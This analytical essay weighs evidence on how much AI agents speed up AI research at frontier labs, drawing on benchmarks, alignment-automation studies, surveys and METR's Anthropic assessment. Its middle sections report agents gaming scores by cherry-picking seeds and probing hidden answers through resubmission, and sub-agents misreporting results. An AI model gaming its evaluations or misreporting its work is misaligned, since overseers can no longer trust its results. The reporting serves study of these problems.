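Rewriting code reduces the time per step, while a better optimizer like Muon reduces the number of steps and so would help even if the code were already perfect. Someone speeding up existing code knows what it should compute, so they can time each attempt and check that the answers haven't changed. A new optimizer changes what the program computes, so its inventor has to train with it, sometimes several times, to find out whether the change helps.

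The two kinds of work are still connected, because many new methods, like DeepSeek's constrained connections, are impractical until somebody makes them fast. An assistant that is very good at rewriting code could do some of that work, which would let a lab test more designs that look too slow on paper. So Anthropic's test is relevant to research on new architectures, even though it contains none.

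*Accelerate Bench* (2026), an outside benchmark of the same skill, reports more modest results. It had 16 agents speed up whole programs on 32 tasks. Almost all the programs still worked correctly afterwards, and every agent got at least 26 tasks right. The two agents that used Claude made programs at least twice as fast on 22 or more tasks. The other fourteen did so on only 8 to 17, and 125 of their 412 correct programs were less than 1.25x faster. These results don't contradict Anthropic's figure, because the programs are different and had different amounts of room for improvement, but they show how much the speedup depends on the starting program.

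### From small models to frontier ones

The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 has about 13,000 times as many. METR cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations that help more as models grow, such as the Transformer. Muon seems to be one of these. Other innovations may fail in large models, as Hyper-Connections did.

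The opposite error, discarding an idea that would help only a large model, may do more harm. An agent that keeps only what improves a two-minute training run will discard every such idea, and nobody will learn that it would have worked. A person with a theory about why an idea should work at scale might persist with it, though such people are often wrong, and a lab can fund only a few of them.

Autoresearch could make 700 attempts because each one took little compute. One of Hugging Face's tests for SmolLM3 took a day and a half on eight chips, so 700 of them would use about 200,000 chip-hours, more than the SmolLM3 team used for all its tests and debugging. A frontier lab has far more chips, but its tests are also larger, and its human researchers want the same chips. With fewer attempts, choosing the right ones matters more, and agents haven't yet shown that they can work without being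 guided by a score that takes little compute to calculate.

METR points out that labs can often check improvements to the later stages of training, or to the cost of running a finished model, without training a new model from scratch. Small tests also give a rough guide to changes in pre-training. Karpathy's 20 changes still worked on a model one size up, which is encouraging, but a frontier model is many sizes larger. Prime Intellect, which ran far more of these experiments than he did, says it has no strong conviction that methods from the speedrun would scale or that anyone would use them to train a real model.

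## Experiments with unclear results

The agents in the training contests could check every attempt against a number. Much of a lab's research has no such number, or has one that changes too little to show whether an idea worked. In April 2026, a group that included Anthropic researchers had a promising training method that AI agents had found by working with small open models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that when the group tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic trains its products with, the score rose by half a point.

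### What half a point can mean

The method repairs faulty training labels. A weak model has labelled the better reply in each pair of chatbot replies, often wrongly. A program asks a stronger model which reply is better, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders, and measures how strongly it prefers one. The program combines the two models' judgements to estimate which labels are wrong, then trains the stronger model on the corrected set.

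The half-point difference was within the range of chance, so the method may have done nothing or helped only a little. It may also work well, but the team's set-up prevented most of the gain. Wen and colleagues suspect the set-up, because they had asked Sonnet 4 only for a one-letter answer, A or B, and the leanings they measured that way were too weak to correct many labels. Letting the model reason before answering might have produced stronger leanings, but they hadn't tried it.

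Repeating the experiment deals with chance, at a price. Suppose the score varies between identical runs by a standard deviation σ, and the gain is d. If the team runs each version n times, the usual rule of thumb (a gain of at least two standard errors) requires

n ≥ 8σ² / d²

If σ and d are both half a point, each version needs eight runs, for 16 in all, and a true half-point gain would still pass the test only about half the time. A quarter-point gain would need 32 runs of each version. Few teams would get the chips for that on a model the size of Sonnet 4.

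Repeating an experiment doesn't reveal faults that affect every run, such as a bug that weakens the method or a carelessly tuned baseline that makes a useless method look good. To find them, somebody has to check the code against a case with a known answer, or think of a way the set-up could be wrong and test it. Each check takes time and may find nothing. Eventually a person or an agent has to decide whether to spend another week on the idea, and no program can score that decision when it is made.

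### A gap with a known size

The agents had found the method while working on a problem with a very good score. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supply the answers. Researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is

gap recovered = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

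where the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and a new method reaches 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel, each in its own workspace, and shared findings and code through a forum. The student model had about 4 billion parameters and the teacher half a billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The agents could get a score from a remote server whenever they asked. Two human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

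The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Assuming eight-hour days, the two people worked 112 hours over seven days, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent their own. People chose the problem, built the score, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Agents without those directions soon drifted towards the same few ideas, but they still recovered nearly three times as much of the gap as the people did.

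Some of the agents' methods were odd enough that Wen and colleagues call them "alien". One, which reached 0.75, favoured training examples with the same label as their neighbours in the strong model's internal map of meanings, and discarded the worst half. Each part of this method has a long history, but the researchers hadn't thought of combining the parts. Several directions they had expected to fail also worked.

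The agents also gamed the score. Some trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next model. Others changed a single answer and resubmitted to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer to that question. The team hadn't foreseen these tricks, though it detected and disqualified the entries. A lab that has agents optimize a score has to prevent them from gaming it.

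According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic chose this problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation". The company warns that most problems in alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, are less neat. The agents' best method, found on chat data, recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The next best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made the model worse at coding. The third test, on Sonnet 4, produced the half-point gain. Anthropic's summary describes the method used there as the agents' most effective, but the technical write-up identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, when another had scored 0.93. The trial was therefore a weaker test of the agents' best work than the summary implies.

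### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents could train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These agents had a broader set of scores to work with.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user believes otherwise |
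| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
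| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four copies of Claude Opus 4.8 surveyed the published research, and then five more worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent picked a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. Another model checked that the code followed the rules, including a ban on copying behaviour from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five public benchmarks.

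For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies them and takes a root. If a method closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 0.4 but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the others. When the researchers let agents work on a single benchmark, the improvements didn't carry over to other tests.

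When the agents had several benchmarks to work with, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods nearly always beat the untrained model in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't fix a bad setting or try again, which is most of what the agents did. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and preserved the model's general ability. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison,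 and add that researchers at frontier labs might have done better.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by luck. The agents seem to have understood this. One called resubmitting the same model "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers excluded 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a higher score.

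By default, the agents mostly followed the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from better answers of its own, an approach with a well-known precedent. The researchers then ran two searches in which an AI judge rejected any method it didn't find novel enough. On a 100-point scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively. The more novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the earlier ones. In the simulated conversations, the more novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Prime Intellect's agents had made no progress under a similar rule, but they were trying to beat a heavily optimized training program, which had much less room for improvement.

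One part of the study came closer to a frontier lab's own work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could create training data but not new training methods. It tested more than 50 datasets, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for those same conversations, so the result may overstate how well the training would work elsewhere. Two of the study's three authors had Anthropic affiliations, and the company benefits when Claude looks like a capable researcher.

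### Two papers their own authors rejected

The best test so far of research without a score appeared in the same month. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't yet made them public. The team gave an agent the central question of each paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work. The agent couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public, and the graders had spent months on the questions.

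One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector for a model that makes predictions from tables of numbers, to warn when the data fed to it have become unlike the data it started with. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for chips.

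It did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote up the results. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. The authors then rejected both papers, giving the one on personalities 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6.

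Both sets of authors found the agent's early hypotheses sensible and similar to the ones they had started with. But it tested them on small datasets that it had made up or picked by hand, and when an idea failed on one of these, it dropped the idea for good. In the detector project, it considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left and spent them on a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

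A small experiment can lead an agent to reject a good idea. Suppose one of the six ideas works, and a small experiment has a 30% chance of showing it. The agent will discard that idea 70% of the time and record a clean negative result in its notes.

In the personality project, the agent planned to spend about 40 hours comparing three methods. After five hours, it found encouraging results with one and ignored the others. Much later, it compared that method with a rival that had the same training budget, and its main claim no longer held.

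The agent also got plenty of criticism on its drafts, from a separate copy of the model acting as a referee and from outside AI reviewing tools. In about 15 rounds the referee never accepted a paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It never started again with a different approach, and both runs ended with more than half the $3,000 unspent.

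When a repeat of the detector experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked its statistics before believing the result and found a mistake. The copies it had delegated work to misreported results five times, and it caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it had hidden or invented results to make the papers look better.

They repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, in case their set-up had held the agent back. The new agent did better in that it found real data to test on. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left for a large test of the best one. Its paper also made no original contribution.

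Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work on a question they had already answered in their own way. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and says so. The agent had to submit a paper and couldn't report that it had made no progress, which may have pushed it towards a sweeping negative claim. Nobody gave a person six days on the same questions for comparison. The scores are so low, though, that they could still be low after a fair amount of correction for these problems. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited what it would do in frontier AI research.

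### What the labs' logs count

The labs' own records of everyday work contradict this only at first sight, because a task can be open-ended and still have a clear result. Anthropic sorts its staff's coding sessions into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended, and it reported a May 2026 success rate of 76% for the open-ended group. It calls a task open-ended when the task has no clear specification and the engineer doesn't know what the answer looks like. Its example is the upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Nobody knew the cause, but anybody could see whether the crashes had stopped, which is a much clearer result than a half-point gain.

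The success rate has a similar gap, because it depends on sessions needing no correction. If the agent misreads a noisy experiment and the researcher accepts that reading, the session may well count as a success.

Anthropic's next-step test is closer to research judgement. The company took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating something open-ended, such as a poor benchmark score, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

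With 129 moments, each figure could be off by about eight points either way, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain. The level is much less informative, because Anthropic chose moments when it already knew that the human had gone wrong. Similarly, a weaker chess player would often find better alternatives to the moves that lost a stronger player's games, but would still lose a match to that player.

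Anthropic says as much, and ran a check that shows the size of the effect. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions came out better only about 20% of the time. If q is the share of all decisions that are detours, a rough estimate of how often the model would beat the human overall is

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

If one decision in ten is a detour, the formula gives 24%. The result passes 50% only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions are detours, which would be unusual. The formula is crude, because the 20% covers several models and some of the other 80% may be ties, in which the model suggested the same good move. Still, researchers can't ask for help only when the model is likely to do better, because they don't know at the time which decisions are detours. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge could see the path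 the researchers took but had to imagine the one the model suggested.

OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on researchers' requests generally rose from January to July 2026, across several groups of tasks sorted by how long each would take a person. The same analysis found that people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI can count a task as a success however many times someone stepped in, whereas Anthropic doesn't count a session as successful if it needed a correction. If OpenAI's agents succeeded at a hypothetical 70% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help.

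OpenAI also left out every task whose outcome its grading model found uncertain. That is reasonable for a chart of success rates, but it means the figures cover only requests that had a recognizable right answer. They can't show how agents handle requests without one, which are the cases at issue here.

In a September 2026 guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam argued that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger for that improvement to sustain itself. He argued partly from OpenAI's data, which he took to show AI automating only short chunks of research, according to the summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The data support him on work done without help, since even among half-day tasks, people had to step in on most of the successful ones. But OpenAI also says its system can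 carry out well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Whether that counts as automation depends on how much direction the system needs, which OpenAI doesn't say.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* later used a more exact measure, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time. It reported that this length grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts had predicted. OpenAI's September post doesn't give this figure. It shows success rates only in charts, which leave out points with little data, so anyone estimating an 80% length from charts like these has to read it off a curve that may lack the longest tasks. Naam's finding is also compatible with OpenAI's claim that success rose, since slower growth than forecast is still growth. Noahpinion contrasts Naam's view with METR's guess, made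 after studying Anthropic's internal data, that about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress is due to AI. Both could be right, because an agent that can't finish half a day's work alone may still save its user a good deal of time.

AI models did much of the grading in these experiments. Claude judged both of Anthropic's measures, an AI classifier judged OpenAI's tasks, and in the August alignment study models checked that the rules were followed and scored some of the benchmarks. Only the two rejected papers allow a direct comparison with human graders. The AI referee mostly gave "weak reject" to work that the humans rated at or near the bottom of the scale, and one outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Two papers can't establish how lenient AI graders are in general, but leniency is the error one would worry about.

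*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how this could leave a lab confident in research that is wrong, because people and agents may both overlook the same systematic errors on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. In the weak-to-strong project, people could at least see the cheating once they looked, because there was a right answer to compare the results with.

### Newness or the missing score

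Opus 4.8 did the work for both the August alignment study and the two rejected papers, so a difference in the model can't explain why the alignment study went so much better. In that study, it could try a method, get a score within the hour, and try another, about 150 times for each failure. For the rejected papers, it had about 15 verdicts from a referee, each of which made clear that the paper was poor but not which experiment would improve it.

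Newness explains the rejections less well. The questions were unpublished, but the agent's first ideas about them were much like the experts'. It failed because it tested on too little data, gave up on ideas too soon and didn't start over. These are errors of method, like those that Karpathy's research group of agents made. Agents that had a score to improve did well using combinations that the researchers hadn't thought of, and requiring more novelty didn't hurt their benchmark results.

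Newness still seems to affect how far agents get. Agents with a score tended to stay close to methods from the literature, and the training contests produced no fundamentally new method. The lack of a score therefore better explains why agents fail to make progress at all, while newness may help explain why the progress they do make stays close to existing work. The comparison is imperfect because beating an untrained model is much easier than satisfying a conference referee, and nobody has asked expert referees to grade the methods from the alignment study.

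Researchers can also sometimes create the missing score. A detector for changed data is easy to score in principle. Someone could collect real tables that changed over time, then count how many changes the detector catches and how often it raises a false alarm. The agent had to build its own test, and it built a poor one out of artificial changes. Kirgis and colleagues could give a new agent a good test for the same question and see how much better it does. If the new agent finds a working detector, the poor test was the obstacle, but if it keeps discarding good ideas, the cause is something else.

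Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. People at a frontier lab would then spend less time running experiments and more time deciding what to measure. That works only while scoring takes little time and compute. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that observing them reliably may take many long runs.

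## Frontier labs compared with ordinary software firms

Frontier labs differ from ordinary software firms in many ways besides the newness of their work, including their early access to models, practised staff and generous AI budgets. The prediction that newness makes labs gain less from AI assistants holds only if these other things are equal. To test whether lab work is harder to help with, researchers would have to give the same model to equally skilled people in both places. A study of who gains more in practice should instead let each side use whatever it normally has.

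To be comparable, figures for frontier labs and ordinary software firms have to come from the same months, because coding agents changed so much around December 2025. They also have to measure the same thing, because in a single week an engineer might merge eight times as much code as before, finish tasks three times as fast, and produce twice as much useful work. No published study seems to meet all these conditions, but a few pairs of figures meet some of them.

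### Two surveys from the spring of 2026

The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 poll of its research staff was about 4x. METR asked 349 technical workers about the same month, of whom 129 were academics or PhD students, 87 were software engineers, 71 were researchers and 48 were founders or managers. It found most of them through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own contacts. The median respondent thought AI made their tasks three times as fast. Anthropic's median is about a third higher.

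METR doubted that speed was the right thing to ask about, because a researcher with an agent can quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but that the project hardly needed. METR therefore also asked, in three ways, how much more value people produced with AI. One question was how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another was how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The medians for the three questions fell between 1.4x and 2x.

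Anthropic's question falls somewhere in between. It concerned the kinds of project that people would have been working on anyway, which excludes projects that exist only because agents made them easy, but not an unneeded dashboard inside a normal project. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take by hand, which gives a higher figure. If asked about value, Anthropic's staff might also have said 2x, in which case the lead would disappear.

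The two groups also had different models. Anthropic's staff were describing Mythos Preview, which they had before outsiders did. A lab could benefit more than an ordinary firm because its assistant was better, even if its work was harder to help with.

The numbers may be unreliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who know its earlier findings about how people overestimate AI's help, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Anthropic's earlier surveys had fewer than 20 respondents each, and in May METR (2026) recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers.

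The gains in Anthropic's self-reports have since risen very quickly. In November 2025, according to a post wunan shared on LessWrong, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2x. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the average for October 2026 at about 12x among staff using the best internal model, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR's respondents, by contrast, had expected their own gain in value to grow from 2x in March 2026 to 2.5x a year later. They were guessing before the newest models arrived, but it is hard to believe that both groups mean the same thing by these numbers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the 12x as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's gain isn't the whole company's.

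### Code written and hours run

Measures of usage favour the labs much more. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The Next Web reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 4.5% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub. But public GitHub includes students' exercises, hobby projects and the work of people who prefer another company's agent, so the 4.5% is a poor guide to what a software firm does with its own code. Neither percentage measures time saved.

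The amount of code merged is a similarly flawed measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. METR researcher Thomas Kwa used a model that some of his colleagues dispute to try to work out what the increase implies for researchers. A commenter on his post made the bottleneck argument that if engineers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of that other work, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code.

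By the same reasoning, an eightfold increase would mean that the other work had taken no more than an eighth of their time, which seems low. More likely, agents have taken over some of the other work too, or Anthropic now produces a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. One example in the discussion under Kwa's post is a company that can test more product ideas than it used to but finds good ones about as often.

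OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures how long agents ran, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Four agents that each ran for six hours and got nowhere would add three workdays to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread the figure as more than three days of research output for each day that people worked. OpenAI repeats the figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay about how businesses can afford to do more as models improve, so the company has a commercial reason to like it.

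OpenAI also provides the closest thing to a comparison within one firm, reporting that its researchers' use of coding agents is growing faster than use among its other teams. Both groups work for the same company in the same months, presumably with much the same models. If agents were no good at a lab's newest work, one might expect researchers to adopt them more slowly than their colleagues.

The growth figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, however. The median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year, and usage grows quickly from a low base. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and much of their work may be no newer than a product engineer's. The company doesn't say who is in the other teams. Usage also doesn't show whether researchers give agents the hard parts of a project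 or only the routine ones.

Lab staff also vary in how well they use AI. In mid-August, the OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day, over ten times as much as the median researcher. Some of that gap must reflect the kind of work they do, but many researchers may be getting far less from the models than the heaviest users.

### Trials outside the labs

Randomised trials avoid most of this guesswork, but labs don't appear to have published any on their own researchers. METR ran two on open-source developers, whose code is public.

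In the first study, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks on their own projects, and researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (a 0.84x speed-up), though the true slowdown could plausibly have been between 2% and 39%. The developers overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points.

Newness is a poor explanation for that slowdown, because the projects were public and the models could have trained on them. But the developers already knew where everything in the projects was and what it did, so an assistant had less to offer them. That would apply equally to a lab researcher working on training code they wrote themselves.

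METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on over 800 tasks in 143 codebases. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, which are speed-ups of 1.22x and 1.04x. Both results are compatible with no effect. In February, METR (2026) said that the data were unreliable and that the estimated speed-ups were probably too low.

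The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take him twenty hours and AI two.

Suppose a developer has 20 hours of ordinary tasks, which AI speeds up by 1.2x, and one task that would take 20 hours without AI but takes two with it. AI would cut the total from 40 hours to 18.7, a speed-up of 2.1x. If the developer withheld the large task from the trial, the measured speed-up would be 1.2x.

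Developers also ran several agents at once and did other things while they waited, which made their hours hard to count. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. A trial at a lab would have the same problems, and they would probably be worse, since some lab staff have hardly written code by hand for months. METR's 1.2x and Anthropic's 4x therefore don't show that labs gain three times as much, because METR's trial used 2025 models, measured hours instead of impressions, and missed many of the tasks that AI was best at.

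### How fast Anthropic has moved

A lab's results are better evidence than its staff's views of what they achieve, but the results arrive late. METR pointed out in July that progress becomes visible only once a finished model has the new abilities, and that crediting AI with that progress requires estimating what people and computing power contributed.

METR has since attempted that estimate for Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the company showed METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. For progress on well-defined tasks more generally, METR estimated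 a speedup of about 2x, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but it called its 80% figure for AI's share very uncertain. If growth rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Expectations had been lower in July, when Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 wasn't close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and hadn't crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi records that later estimates were higher. Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5x or more, and its report on Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.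 Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the "dramatic" threshold now appears to have been crossed.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR's team disagreed about some of the findings. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, Anthropic's staff were already using AI in the earlier period, so the ratio leaves out whatever help they got then.

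If the estimate is anywhere near right, one frontier lab has gained a good deal from AI despite the newness of its research, though much less than its staff report. If the 12x is accurate for all the work that AI helps with, and the rest gets no help at all, about 54% of the work would have to be unassisted for the company to move 1.7 times as fast. That part might be new ideas, but it might equally be computing time, review or decisions. The calculation is meaningless if the 12x is badly inflated.

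Some evidence suggests that people still do the hardest parts of the research. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He adds that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that exactly how much is hard to say.

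METR's interviewees likewise described research that advances mainly with AI as an assistant. That fits Anthropic's automation index, in which Claude led 26% of research and development work in August and did none of it fully autonomously. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the field has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

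Ordinary software firms have no figure comparable to the 1.9x, because a payroll program or a shopping app has no score on a capabilities index. A firm could count releases, sales or customers, but these depend on demand as much as on how fast its engineers work.

### How far newness could offset a lab's advantages

Matching measurements are not available, so the table uses invented figures to show which measurements would matter. It applies the earlier bottleneck formula to a software firm with 10% novel work and a lab with 30%.

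| Case | Novel work | Speed-up on novel work | Speed-up on the rest | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 10% | 1.2x | 4x | 3.2x |
| Lab with the same assistant | 30% | 1.2x | 4x | 2.35x |
| Lab, better on routine work only | 30% | 1.2x | 8x | 3.0x |
| Lab, better on both | 30% | 1.5x | 8x | 3.5x |
| Lab, better on both, more novel work | 40% | 1.5x | 8x | 2.9x |
| Lab, better on both, with the firm's mix of work | 10% | 1.5x | 8x | 5.6x |

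With the same assistant, the lab gains clearly less than the firm. Early access and fluent staff might double the lab's speed-up on routine work, but it would still gain less overall. To match the firm through routine work alone, the lab would need a 12x speed-up on that work, three times the firm's. If the lab doubled its routine speed-up and also raised its speed-up on novel work from 1.2x to 1.5x, its overall speed-up would be 3.5x, slightly more than the firm's.

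The lab still gains more than the firm does, but in this example newness cancels most of the benefit of having better models and more practised staff. The same advantages would put the lab 72% ahead if it had the firm's mix of tasks, but with 30% novel work it is only 7% ahead.

The lab's lead is also fragile, because the firm moves ahead if novel work takes up more than 34% of the lab's time. Once the lab reaches 3.5x, further progress on routine work helps less. Doubling the routine speed-up again, to 16x, would raise the lab to 4.1x, whereas doubling the novel speed-up to 3x would raise it to 5.3x.

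The lab's early access is a temporary advantage. If the firm gets the same assistant a few months later and learns to use it equally well, it will reach 5.6x, compared with the lab's 3.5x. By then the lab should have a better assistant, but it will have to keep improving its assistants to keep up with the firm, because a greater share of its work will still be novel.

Real values could easily reverse the result. If Anthropic is right that setting direction takes under 10% of the work, and nothing else in the lab is too new for AI to help with, the lab has about the same mix of work as the firm and comes out well ahead. If unfamiliar private code also counts as novel, the lab's share of novel work could be far above 34%. But a software firm has private code too, so its share would also rise, and the comparison depends on how much larger the lab's share is.

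The comparison depends most on how much the lab and the ordinary firm differ in their share of novel work, and on how much better the lab's assistant is at novel work. The usual evidence, such as lines of code or agent hours, mostly reflects routine work, which is the least informative part of the comparison once assistants are good at it.

### Delays that look like newness

A lab could also gain less than a software firm for reasons unrelated to newness. Suppose the lab's assistant sped up all hands-on work by 8x, whether the work was new or not. If waiting for experiments took up 21% of the time before AI, and AI didn't shorten the waits, the lab would still speed up by only 3.2x overall, like the firm in the table. Software firms also wait for tests and code reviews, but testing a web page rarely occupies hundreds of chips for days.

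People can work on something else during an experiment, so waiting mainly delays a lab when the next decision depends on the result. More agents also make more requests for the same chips. A study that measured only how long projects take would wrongly count some of these delays as effects of the research being new, so it would have to record waiting time separately.

Security restrictions can also hold a lab back. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the chip capacity given to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving capacity to other models. OpenAI took this as a sign that it will always find other uses for its chips. It also means that, for a while, much of the lab's work went ahead without its strongest assistant, and an outside firm with an unrestricted model might have been at less of a disadvantage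 than usual.

Some of the missing measurements would be fairly easy to collect. METR suggests repeating the same survey inside the big AI companies, and thinks managers may judge the gains better than the people doing the work. It is also considering trials with fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding back the tasks that AI does best. Such trials could give lab researchers and engineers at other firms the same tasks and the same model.

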